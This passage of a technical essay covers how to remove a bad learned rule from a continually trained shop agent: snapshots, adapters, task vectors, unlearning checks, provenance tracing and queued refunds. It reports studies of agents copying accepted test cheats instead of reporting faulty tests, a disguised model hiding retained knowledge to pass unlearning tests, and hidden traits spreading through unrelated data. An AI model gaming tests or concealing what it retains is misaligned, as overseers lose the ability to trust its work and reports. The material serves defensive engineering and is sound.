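| Restore and replay | Load a clean snapshot, then rerun the later updates without the bad data | Storage, a detailed log and repeated training | Anything the model learned only from the bad data | A separate retraining gives the same weights |
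| Subtract a task vector | Train a clean snapshot on the bad data, then subtract a scaled copy of the change from the current model | A short training run and a clean snapshot | Some other knowledge | Compare answers with a retrained model's, using new wording |
| Unlearn approximately | Train the current model to give up the bad data | A short training run | Some related knowledge | Test new wording and related topics, and repeat after every later update |

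Only the first three methods can be exact. The last two save time or storage, but the shop has to measure how well they worked.

### Snapshots and what they take up

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so thirty nightly snapshots would take up 4.2 terabytes. An adapter with 2.73 million weights at the same precision takes up about 5.5 megabytes, and thirty copies about 164 megabytes. An adapter for a 70-billion-weight model would probably be larger, but one a hundred times as large would take up only 546 megabytes.

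To continue training from a snapshot exactly as before, the shop needs to save the optimiser's state as well as the weights. X includes this state in what a system must restore, because two models with the same weights can learn differently from the next example if their optimisers hold different values. The widely used Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for every weight. At four bytes each, these add 560 gigabytes to each snapshot, bringing the total to 700 gigabytes. If each night's training starts with a fresh optimiser, the shop needs to save only the weights.

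Restoring a snapshot is fast and exact, but it removes the valid lessons learned since. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured this effect. They taught small language models two sets of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep, and then restored the weights from before either set. The restored models had a loss of 6.6 on the facts they should have kept, compared with 2.4 for models retrained on those facts alone. The loss is a negative log-probability, so the difference of 4.2 means the restored models typically gave the correct facts about 1/67 of the probability that the retrained models did.

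A snapshot is therefore most useful when the shop catches the error within a day or so, or when the model is doing enough harm to outweigh the loss of some good lessons.

### Detaching an adapter

An adapter can be as easy to remove as a memory record if the base weights have stayed fixed. The shop stops sending conversations to the adapter, unloads it and confirms that the base weights still have the right checksum. It can also run a fixed set of prompts and compare the output probabilities with those it recorded before the adapter existed.

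The main loss from unloading an adapter is the other lessons in the same file. Using separate adapters limits this loss. In some tests, Zhang and colleagues trained one for each of 15 software packages and one for each persona. The shop could likewise train separate adapters for returns, deliveries and product advice. But if it trained the delivery adapter while the returns adapter was loaded, unloading the returns adapter would leave the delivery adapter running on a different model from the one it was trained with.

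Unlike unloading an adapter, subtracting a merged one can leave rounding errors in the weights. One common two-byte format has no value between 1 and about 1.008, so if a weight of 1 should increase by 0.003, the computer rounds the result back to 1. Subtracting 0.003 later gives 0.997, which the computer rounds to about 0.996 instead of the original 1. The shop should therefore keep the original file even if it also has the adapter.

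### The recoverability factor

Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, proposes a score for how completely a model returns to its earlier behaviour:

RF = 1 − D(f₀ ‖ f_rec) / D(f₀ ‖ f_adapt)

Here f₀ is the model before it learned something, f_adapt is the model afterwards, and f_rec is the model after an attempt to undo the learning. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models' output probabilities differ. A recoverability factor of 1 means the original behaviour has been restored, and 0 means the attempt achieved nothing.

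Konduru compared adapters with direct changes to the weights of two Qwen models. Removing the adapter gave a factor of 1, while changing the weights directly gave a factor of 0 at every strength tested. The remaining divergence grew with the size of the direct change, from 0.169 to 14.7 on the model with 1.5 billion weights and from 0.355 to 15.6 on the model with 3 billion. Konduru concludes that reversibility depends on where a model stores what it learns, and that better training methods cannot provide it.

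The comparison is unfair to weight changes because Konduru kept the original weights when testing adapters but discarded them when testing direct changes. Unloading an adapter works because the base model is still there. For direct changes, there was no snapshot to restore, so f_rec was f_adapt. This made the fraction in the formula 1 and the factor 0, whatever the change had been. With a snapshot, the factor would have been 1 for weight changes too, as Konduru's proposition about identical weights implies. Another table in the paper lists a recoverability of 30%, 40% and 10% for direct weight changes on models of three sizes, which does not fit a factor of 0.

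The result is still a useful warning to anyone who fine-tunes without saving the old weights. However, the factor has another problem as a measure of success, because it gives a high score for returning to the original model even when that discards valid lessons. In the example with one weight, going back to 0 would score a perfect 1. The shop could fix this by replacing f₀ in the formula with a model retrained without the bad data. The scores below use ordinary distances from the correct value of 5.

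| Action | Final weight | Distance from 5 | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Subtract the logged change | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Restore the first snapshot | 0 | 5 | −4 |
| Retrain without the rule | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting the logged change is no better than doing nothing, and restoring the snapshot is worse. Calculating the revised score for a real model would require the retrained model that most teams are trying to avoid building. They could still calculate it for a small trial model when choosing a method.

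*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is further evidence that weight changes can be reversible if developers plan for it. The method starts from a model that stores each weight as a 4-bit code. Many nearby values round to the same code, so a weight can be adjusted slightly without changing its code. The researchers teach the model new facts using only such adjustments, which they keep in a separate file. Removing the file restores the released model exactly. In two runs on an 8-billion-weight model, they taught it six sets of facts in a row, and all 6.9 billion weights they checked still rounded to their original codes after every set.

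The room for adjusting the weights runs out as the model learns. Liu and colleagues then consolidate by rounding the adjusted weights to new codes, which changed 1.1% to 34.6% of the codes, depending on the run. Removing the adjustments after that restores only the consolidated model. Anything that survived the rounding is part of the base model, so the operator needs a snapshot from before the consolidation to remove it.

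### Restoring a snapshot and replaying what followed

Replay can remove one lesson exactly and keep the later ones. In the one-weight example, the shop returns the weight to 0, leaves out the refund rule and repeats the lesson with target 10, which gives the correct answer of 5.

Korth and colleagues describe a transaction by its program, because a list of its changes is valid only for the state it originally ran on. Replay follows the same principle by recalculating each later gradient at the new weights instead of reapplying the old changes.

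If the shop trains its model every night for 30 nights and the refund rule enters on night 12, the work needed to remove it depends partly on how often the shop saved snapshots.

| Snapshots kept | Storage, weights only | Start from | Updates to rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every night | 4.2 TB | Night 11 | 18 |
| Nights 7, 14, 21 and 28 | 560 GB | Night 7 | 22 |

Nightly snapshots take up 3.64 terabytes more than weekly ones but save only four reruns. In either case, the shop has to repeat the 18 updates after night 12, since every later snapshot contains the rule. Weekly snapshots may therefore be better for a large model, as long as the shop also keeps the training data and settings for each night.

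Repeating the training can take days, and the shop needs a safe model in the meantime. It could run the night 11 model, or put the current model back into service with refunds turned off.

Replay works only if the later data doesn't also contain the mistake. If the model wrote some of its own practice conversations after learning the refund rule, replaying them would teach it the rule again, so the shop would have to find and remove them. The shop also can't recreate the conversations customers would have had with a model that never knew the rule, so even an exact replay only approximates what would have happened without the mistake.

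### Subtracting a task vector

A task vector is the change in a model's weights from training on a particular task. Subtracting this vector from the model's weights can weaken what the model learned from the task. The simplest way to find the vector is to train the current model on the unwanted data, but the current model has already learned that data.

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, get the vector from an earlier snapshot instead. They take a snapshot with weights θ₀ that has never seen the unwanted data and train it on that data to get θ₁. They then subtract the change from the current model, scaled by a number α:

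θ_unlearned = θ_current − α · (θ₁ − θ₀)

In the one-weight example, training the clean snapshot on the refund rule moves the weight from 0 to 2, so the vector is 2. Subtracting half of it from the current weight of 6 gives the correct value, 5. If the shop trained the current model on the rule instead, the weight would move from 6 to 5, and the vector would be −1. Subtracting that would push the weight above 6, away from the correct value. The example is much simpler than a language model, but it shows why the starting point matters. It also shows why α is hard to choose, since the shop knows that one half is correct only because it can work out the answer by hand.

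One of Rezaei and colleagues' tests closely resembles the false refund rule. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on false statements about well-known people and other subjects, which lowered its accuracy on questions about those subjects from 64.8% to 44.3%. They then tried several ways to restore the original knowledge.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No unlearning | 44.3% |
| Task vector from the current model | 44.5% |
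| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 48.5% |
| Task vector from the snapshot just before the false statements | 64.0% |
| Model that never saw the false statements | 64.8% |

NPO, a common unlearning method, trains a model to avoid the unwanted answers. It recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy, while the snapshot's task vector recovered nearly all of it.

The method was less faithful in a test with facts about invented authors. A language model judged whether each answer was closest to a retrained model's answer, the original fact or an incorrect alternative. On the two larger models, even the best version's answers were closest to the retrained model's on only about 45% of questions about the authors it should have forgotten. It avoided the original facts much more often, so it was better at removing them than at reproducing a retrained model's answers.

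The vector can still work if the model has learned other things since. Rezaei and colleagues taught a smaller Llama model about the authors, then trained it on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text. With a vector from before it learned about the authors, the model avoided the unwanted facts on 83% of questions, the same as a retrained model. With a vector from between the two rounds of training, the figure was 73%.

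For a 70-billion-weight model, the three sets of weights in the formula take up 420 gigabytes. The amount of computation depends mainly on how much unwanted data there is, so this method can require much less than replaying weeks of training. The shop could use it as a temporary repair while a full replay runs, or as a permanent one if it has kept a clean snapshot but not the records needed for replay.

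### Approximate unlearning and the retrained model

If there is no clean snapshot, the shop has to modify the current model. It can use gradient ascent or NPO on the refund conversations, usually while also training on conversations whose lessons it wants to keep. This needs little storage and often little time, but the model may learn to avoid the answers it was tested on without losing what led to them.

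Yang and Yeung compared such methods with retraining across 45 combinations of model and random seed, using models from five families with up to about 2 billion weights. For each combination, they repeated the training without the unwanted facts to make a reference model. Methods that pushed down the unwanted answers, such as gradient ascent and NPO, produced models that diverged from the reference by about 5 to 7. For methods that tried to restore the earlier behaviour, the divergence was about 2 to 4. Some of these subtracted a task vector, while others trained the model to match its old answers on the unwanted facts and its current answers on everything else.

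Suppression often went too far, making the unwanted answers less likely than they were for a model that had never seen them. In the shop, an agent trained this way to stop refunding opened goods could also refuse refunds to customers whose goods arrived broken.

As Yang and Yeung point out, the divergences are limited because they were measured on questions with the same wording as the training data. On reworded questions, models that seemed close to the reference still assigned about 17 times as much probability to the unwanted facts as models that had never learned them. Restoration therefore imitated the retrained model better on the training wording, but a low divergence there is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

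Even retraining does not give unlearning a single exact result to match unless the operator fixes the software and hardware, as X does. When Yang and Yeung repeated the same retraining, the results typically differed by up to 0.93 on the log-probability scale for nine facts in ten, and by up to 2.92 in the least consistent family. A sensible tolerance for unlearning is at least as large as this difference.

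### Checking removal without a retrained model

Most operators do not have a retrained model to compare with, so Yang and Yeung tried to do without one. Their first certificate set fixed limits on how much a model could remember and how much other knowledge it could lose. Retrained models passed in only 1 of 45 cases, so the limits were clearly wrong.

A simpler screen worked better. It tests a model on reworded versions of the unwanted facts and on similar invented facts that it has never seen. If the unwanted facts are noticeably easier for the model, it has not forgotten them. The screen rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained one in 44.

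The test needs enough questions to be able to reject a candidate model. With four unwanted facts and four comparison facts, there are 70 ways to divide the ranks between the two groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 70. If the shop tests 20 candidates and wants no more than a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting any, each rejection needs a p-value of at most 1 in 400. A test with only these eight facts could never reject a candidate, however much it remembered. With 16 comparison facts instead of four, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 4,845. Adding comparison facts requires no extra training, so there is little reason to use only four.

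A model that passes the screen may still hold the knowledge. Yang and Yeung left the knowledge in a model but subtracted 10 from the scores of the words in the unwanted answers just before it produced its output. This disguised model passed their full set of question-based tests in 12 of 45 cases. A short round of retraining on the unwanted facts would expose it, because the knowledge would return at once. The shop should run that test on a copy and then delete the copy.

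This kind of test doesn't work for facts that a model can infer from the remaining data. Suppose the shop deletes the false refund rule, but hundreds of other conversations show agents accepting opened goods. A properly retrained model might still infer that refunds are allowed, and a test that expects complete ignorance would reject it. Yang and Yeung saw this with the benchmark of invented authors, where their screen rejected every candidate. They prove that, under their assumptions, reliably choosing the best candidate requires either a retrained model or measurements that show how much a retrained model would know.

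The right goal depends on why the shop wants to undo the learning. To honour a customer's deletion request, it should aim to match a retrained model, even if that model can still guess the fact. If the shop wants to stop wrongful refunds, that may not be enough, and it should also train the correct policy into the model.

### Lessons that come back and damage nearby

An agent that keeps learning after an unlearning procedure may also recover what it was made to forget. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used NPO to make a model forget BBC news articles. Its score for reproducing the articles word for word fell from 58.40 to 2.53. They then fine-tuned the model on unrelated puzzles about what pronouns refer to, and the score rose to 57.27.

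Their remedy adds a penalty during unlearning that makes the model less sensitive to later training on unrelated data. With this penalty, the score for the news articles stayed at 0 after every round of fine-tuning they tried. The penalty also worked when the later training used a different dataset from the one in the penalty. On a Llama model, unlearning took 118 minutes with the penalty and 15 minutes without it.

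The protection was weaker against training on the unwanted data itself. In a test on hazardous knowledge, the researchers trained models on just 60 of the examples the models were supposed to have forgotten. The error rate on questions about that knowledge, which should stay high, fell from 68% to 54% with the penalty and to 36% without it. The error rate before unlearning was also 36%, so the version without the penalty had lost all the benefit of unlearning.

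The shop's nightly training is the kind of later change that can bring back an old lesson, which is another reason to keep the refund tests in its release gate.

Approximate unlearning can also damage knowledge the shop wanted to keep. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for unlearning knowledge related to biological weapons, using 352,961 questions at different distances from that target. It used Wikipedia to find related subjects and measured distance by the similarity of their articles. All eight methods lowered accuracy most on subjects close to the target, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance. Two methods caused large losses even on distant subjects.

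The methods also left much of the targeted subject in place. Performance dropped much less on questions about almost the same topic than on the original test items, so an operator who checked only those items would overestimate how much the model had forgotten. Checking only general knowledge would miss most of the damage.

The shop can build a small version of this test around the refund rule.

| Distance from the rule | Example | Correct result |
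|---|---|---|
| The rule itself | A customer wants to return an opened kettle | No refund |
| New wording | A customer has broken the seal on a box and changed their mind | No refund |
| Close relation | An opened kettle turns out to be faulty | A refund, if the policy allows it |
| More distant | A customer wants to exchange an unopened kettle | An exchange |
| Unrelated | A customer asks when a parcel will arrive | The correct delivery date |

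The shop needs these tests even if the unlearning method has a good record. In *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, Shen and Li (2026) examined unlearned image models released by other researchers. They recalculated some stored statistics about the data without changing the trained weights. This changed accuracy on the removed data by more than 1.2 percentage points in 47 of 221 models. Eight of those 47 came from a method whose average had barely changed. Language models do not have these statistics, so the figures do not apply to them, but a method's average can also hide problems in individual language models.

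### What no change to the weights can compensate

Korth and colleagues left Gray's real actions out of their theory. No change to the weights can undo these actions, which include sending emails and issuing refunds. Even perfect retraining does not help a customer who was wrongly turned away because of a clumsy attempt at unlearning.

Copies of the weights held outside the shop keep the rule too, and other models and datasets may have absorbed it from the agent's output. If the bad update contained private information, anyone who has read it will still know it after it is deleted from the model.

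The shop may also lose some valid lessons if it restores an old snapshot after deleting the conversations it would need for a replay. The agent can then relearn those lessons only from new customers, who will face some of the same mistakes in the meantime.

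## Tracing what else a bad update has influenced

Removing the false refund rule from the model's weights does not remove it from what the shop's agents have written since the model learned it. A summary, procedure or training example based on the rule can reintroduce it, so the shop has to find every one. The same problem arises in databases whenever one transaction reads what another has written.

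### One undo that forces others

*Schedule Properties*, course notes from the University of New South Wales, describes a chain of three transactions. The first writes a value X, the second reads X and writes Y, and the third reads Y and writes Z. If the first aborts, the second must abort too, because it relied on a value that is no longer valid. The third must then abort as well, although it never used X directly. Database engineers call this a cascading abort, and Korth and colleagues warn that it can force an uncontrollable number of transactions to abort.

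When a transaction aborts, any transaction that read its uncommitted data must abort too, but the system cannot abort one that has already committed. Isolation prevents such cascades by stopping transactions from reading each other's uncommitted data.

This protection ends at commit. The refund rule passed its checks and agents then used it for weeks, so it is too late to stop them from reading it. The shop can either undo everything that depends on the rule, as in a cascading abort, or decide what to do with each dependent item separately. Both options require a list of which items depend on which others.

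### Davies and Bjork's ledger

Charles Davies and Lawrence Bjork designed a system in the early 1970s that would have kept such a list. According to Gray, their "general ledger" stored every value an item had ever had, along with the dependencies between transactions. When someone found an error, a compensating transaction would run, and the system would pass the corrected value to every transaction that had used the wrong one.

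The ledger was part of their broader idea of spheres of control. A sphere is a boundary around the effects of a set of operations. While the effects stay inside it, the system can revoke them without anyone else's agreement. In a review on DBLP, an index of computer science papers, Ramamritham wrote that anyone working on advanced transactions who reads the old paper is bound to ask what else is new.

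Few engineers adopted the ledger, because they expected it to be slow and need too much bookkeeping. Gray also reports that Graham Wood of the University of Newcastle showed the dependency information grows exponentially.

Suppose each new record draws on three earlier ones, each of which drew on three others. Ten steps back, there are up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, lines of descent. Saving all of them with every record would soon make the store unmanageable. But if each record lists only its direct parents, a million records need three million links, which take up 48 megabytes at 16 bytes each. The system has to follow these links only when someone finds an error. Storage is therefore a minor problem for an agent's memory today, much smaller than the problem of missing links.

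### What a provenance record has to hold

A learned update's provenance is the record of the sources and earlier updates it came from. To trace the refund rule both backwards and forwards, the shop needs five things for every update.

| Field | Entry for the refund rule | What the shop can find with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The conversation and the lookup tool's reply | Other lessons from the same faulty tool |
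| Parent updates | None | Earlier lessons that may share the blame |
| Model version | The release that wrote the rule | Everything else that release wrote |
| Training run | None yet; later, every run that used the rule | Adapters and weights that absorbed it |
| Consumers | Each agent and conversation that retrieved it | Refunds, emails and notes that followed |

The list of consumers is easy to overlook because reading changes nothing in the store. If an agent retrieves the rule and pays a refund but writes no note, no new memory record lists the rule as its parent. The memory service can record these reads by logging every search result it returns, with the time and the conversation.

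The provenance record also has to outlast the update it describes. If the shop deletes the rule and its record together, it loses its only way to find what the rule influenced. The shop can erase the rule's text, for example if a customer asks, and still keep the identifier and the links.

### From one bad record to an adapter

Suppose the refund rule is item A, and the shop's records show five items that descend from it.

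| Item | Direct parents | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| A: refund rule | A faulty lookup | Deletes it |
| B: summary of lessons about returns | A and four sound records | Rebuilds it from the four |
| C: note about a customer's preferred delivery times | A conversation in which the agent had also retrieved A | Checks it and keeps it |
| D: returns procedure | B and the written policy | Rebuilds it from the new B and tests it |
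| E: training set of 2,000 conversations | A and D, which agents used in 150 of them | Removes the 150 |
| F: adapter | E | Unloads it and retrains it on the other 1,850 |

The search starts at A and finds B, C and E, which list A as a parent or came from a conversation that retrieved A. It then looks for the children of those three and finds D and F. D leads back to E, which the search has already visited, so it stops there.

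As with the saga's compensations, the shop should take the items out of service from the bottom up, starting with the adapter. Rebuilding goes in the opposite order because the new procedure depends on the new summary, and the new adapter depends on the cleaned training set.

If removing the bad parent leaves an item with no sound source, the shop deletes the item. If some sound sources remain, the shop rebuilds the item from them. If the item would have been the same without the rule, it can stay. For example, the agent had the refund rule in its context when it wrote the note about delivery times, but the customer would have preferred the same times anyway.

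Korth and colleagues illustrate the choice with a customer who returns a purchase. The sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. The seller's policy determines whether to cancel the order or remove the name, since the answer cannot be found in the dependency records.

*MemTX* applies a stricter rule, revoking any belief derived from a withdrawn one even if a second, sound source also supports it. To restore the belief, an agent would have to write it again as a new record. This is a safe default for payments, but in a long chain it could discard a lot of good work.

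The shop can avoid some rebuilding by comparing each rebuilt item with the old one. If the new summary leads to the same procedure, everything built on that procedure can stay. Software build tools do this too, but they compare files exactly. A language model rarely words a summary the same way twice, so a person or a test would have to check whether the meaning had changed.

### Finding examples inside a training run

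Even a careful record misses some of what a bad update influenced, because an agent can restate a lesson without citing it. Every system in MemTX's tests failed on such cases. With training, the record can show that 150 wrongful refunds went into a run, but not how much any one conversation changed the model, because each training step averages over many examples.

That matters most when the shop notices bad behaviour and does not know which examples caused it. Data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would change if a given example had been missing from its training. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested four attribution methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They retrained the model 400 times and used rank correlation to measure how well each method predicted the results. A score of 1 means a method put the outcomes in exactly the right order,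 and 0 means it had no predictive value.

| Method | What it needs besides the training data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Saved states from throughout the training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few saved states | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | One saved model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | One saved model; it also compresses the gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC works backwards through the entire training run, so an operator can use it only if they controlled the training and either saved its intermediate states or can repeat the run exactly. With just the finished model, the shop would get only a weak guide to what the bad update influenced. Replay needs much the same records, so saving them helps with both tracing and replay.

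Repetition makes some methods much less accurate. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 4 billion weights a set of invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each one. They measured recall, the share of the right documents that a method ranked at the top. When one document taught each fact, recall was about 0.9 for a method called TRAK and 0.70 for EK-FAC. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, recall fell below 0.1 for TRAK and to 0.45 for EK-FAC. The shop may have the same problem, since a routine like that of Dennis and colleagues turns each idea into dozens of practice conversations.

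Yu and colleagues trace part of the failure to the usual training loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next word. They compare it with another loss, the negative log-odds −log(p/(1 − p)), and show that the gradients differ by a single factor:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the factor is 0.01. The words that taught the fact then contribute very little to the document's score, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution further. Yu and colleagues switched to the second loss and scored each document by only its highest-scoring words. These two changes raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. However, the tests covered only answers of a single word or symbol, and an operator has to choose how many words to count without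 knowing the right number.

Ordinary keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive words. The refund rule has fewer distinctive words, since "opened", "unsealed" and "used once" can all describe the same kettle. In *DataDignity* (2026), the best method ranked the right source in its top ten for 77.2% of plain queries, averaged over nine models, but only 44.4% of queries with disguised wording. *DATE-LM* (2025) found that no attribution method was best on every task and that simple alternatives sometimes did well enough.

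The shop should therefore treat the conversations found by keyword search and attribution as possible causes of the wrongful refunds. It can test them by training a small trial model without those conversations and checking whether the wrongful refunds stop. Quirke and colleagues ran a similar test on a 7-billion-weight model that had learned about biosecurity. Removing the 10% of training text that MAGIC ranked as most influential and retraining the model raised its loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random.

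### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Searching for refunds also misses training data that affects a model without mentioning the subject. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and trained a second copy of the same base model on the rest. This student model often came to prefer owls too, although it had never seen the instruction or the word "owl". *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed 23% to 38% of the lists and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest.

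The effect depended on the two models sharing a base or behaving very similarly. Later work has found weaker transfer between different models. For example, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) detected the signal between two variants of one model family, but it was fainter than within a single variant.

Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect peaked at middling adapter sizes and disappeared when all the weights were trained, and concluded that it was a fragile by-product of LoRA. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the learning rate tuned separately for each size, and found that transfer grew stronger as the adapter got smaller, with no peak in the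 middle. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights can also pass on a trait, but it takes far more data.

The tuned comparison is the more convincing of the two, because a fixed learning rate can make a small adapter look worse than it is. Its result also suggests a trade-off for the shop, since adapters are the easiest weight changes to remove but seem the most likely to pick up hidden traits from another model's output.

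Tests can also miss a hidden trait. Nief and colleagues trained a student on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, using the model's standard opening instruction. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given that instruction but in 12.9% without it, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. The shop's release tests should therefore use the opening instructions from training as well as those customers will encounter. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so testing only for the original trait can miss the effect.

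Vo and colleagues followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each student was a fresh copy of the base model, trained only on number lists from the previous generation. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The base model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The exact rates may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of their three chains for having teachers that produced plenty of usable lists. When the researchers removed the opening instruction, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but they still found a trace of the trait in the model's internal activity on every prompt.

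Checking what the text says does not solve the problem either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), models with a favourite animal paraphrased ordinary sentences. Student models trained on the paraphrases became 19.1 percentage points more likely to prefer dolphins when the sentences had nothing to do with dolphins, and 18.1 points more likely when the sentences contradicted the preference. The paper suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that produced it.

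This is why the provenance record needs the model version. Suppose adapter F wrote 5,000 practice conversations about late parcels before the shop unloaded it. None mentions a refund, so a text search would find nothing wrong, but the record shows which model wrote them. The shop can regenerate them with a clean model, which is probably less work than proving them harmless. Nobody has shown a refund rule being passed on this way, and many of the experiments concern simple preferences such as a favourite animal. The precaution makes the most sense when the next model will start from the same base model.

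### Agents that copy what they see

A bad lesson can also spread between agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code failed. Agents had instructions to report such a problem and not to write code just to pass the test. Only 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, and 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat also broke the rule, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

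Many agents still cheated when the cheat was labelled as wrong. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

These results show a weakness in the accountant's practice of leaving a wrong entry in the books beside its correction. An agent that reads both may follow the wrong entry as an example, where an auditor would understand that it was a mistake. The shop should keep the wrong refund rule and its correction in an audit log that working agents cannot search, and leave only the correct policy in their memory. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the shared record stops it from spreading.

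The copying was also hard to detect by comparing text, because in the first experiment every agent that cheated wrote its own code. The log of consumers is more useful, since it lists the agents that saw the rule. The shop should end those agents' open conversations, because agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. Of these agents, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

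Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, cheating had reached 30% when honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings. In smaller teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had not. A warning about a suspicious rule is therefore most useful before the shop commits the rule.

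Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the rates are weak evidence about refunds. Vaid also leaves open whether an accepted cheat does lasting harm once it enters a shared memory or a training set.

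### Copies beyond recall

The dependency graph covers only the shop's own systems. If the shop gave adapter F to a partner in May, the graph's last entry for that copy is the delivery. The partner may since have merged the adapter into its own model, trained it further or used its answers as training data. Anyone who downloaded a full set of weights could have done the same and passed on the result.

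The shop can at least prepare for this when it exports a file. It should record the recipient, date, checksum and base model. It can also ask recipients to keep the same records and to forward any recall notice. If the refund rule entered on night 12, the shop can then look up who received a version from that night or later and notify only them.

A checksum identifies only an unchanged copy. Merging, compressing or retraining the weights gives the file a new checksum, even if the model still refunds opened goods. The recall notice should therefore include test conversations, such as the customer with the opened kettle, so that recipients can check whatever model they now run. It should also warn anyone who trained a model on the adapter's answers, especially if that model has the same base model as the adapter.

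Serving the adapter only from the shop's own computers avoids most of these problems, but the shop still cannot delete the partner's saved answers.

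## Holding back and compensating actions in the outside world

Restoring the model's weights doesn't bring back money the shop has paid to customers by mistake. Gray's rule is to delay such actions until commit. When the agent calls the refund tool, the tool therefore puts a request in a queue, and the shop sends the money only after the task has passed its checks.

### A queue of pending actions

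Without a queue, a program that crashes can lose a refund or pay it twice. If it pays the customer first and crashes before recording the payment, it finds no record when it restarts and pays again. If it records the payment first and crashes before paying, the books show a refund that the customer never received.

To avoid both errors, the shop saves the decision to grant a refund and the request to the bank in the same database, in one transaction, so a crash leaves either both or neither. A separate program reads the queued requests, sends each one to the bank and marks it as done. Each request has a unique number that stays the same every time the program sends it.

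| When the crash happens | What the queue holds | What happens on restart |
|---|---|---|
| Before commit | Nothing | The agent starts the task again |
| After commit, before sending | Refund 841-1, pending | The program sends it |
| After sending, before marking it as done | Refund 841-1, pending | The program sends it again, and the bank recognises the number and does not pay twice |
| After marking it as done | Refund 841-1, done | Nothing |

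The third case works only if the bank keeps a list of the numbers it has seen and the shop's software gives a repeated call the same number. If a refund call times out, a language model may write another one, and software that gives every call a new number would then pay twice. If the software instead bases the number on the order and the purpose, such as the first refund on order 841, the second call is a harmless duplicate. A second refund on that order would need the number 841-2, and a rule or a person has to decide whether a call is a retry or a second refund.

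Some services, including ordinary email, don't check for duplicates. After a crash, the system described in *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) resends an action that may already have gone out only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it flags the action for someone to investigate. A customer might therefore miss an email but would not receive two. For a refund, the shop could ask the bank whether it has already received the number.

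### Checking a whole task before release

Cordon treats all the steps of a task as one transaction. It makes file changes in a shadow copy that only the agent can see. Messages and calls to outside services go into a queue called the effect outbox. Each entry lists the destination, the content, the earlier results it depends on, the agent's permission to send it, the request number and whether it has been sent. When the task ends, Cordon checks the file changes and the queue together, then either applies the changes to the real files and releases the queue, or discards both.

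Checking an agent's steps together can reveal problems that checking each step separately would miss. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarises the log and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the message could pass on something derived from the key. Cordon has recorded that the message came from the log, so it can stop the message before anyone reads it.

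Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each led an agent towards a harmful action. Without protection, the agent carried out the action every time. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 of the actions, noticed 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the tasks around the risks that Cordon checks for, such as leaked secrets and mass deletions, so this result is weak evidence about other risks. The shop's wrongful refund involves no secret or deletion, and it would probably pass because the agent had permission to pay and a record that supported the payment.

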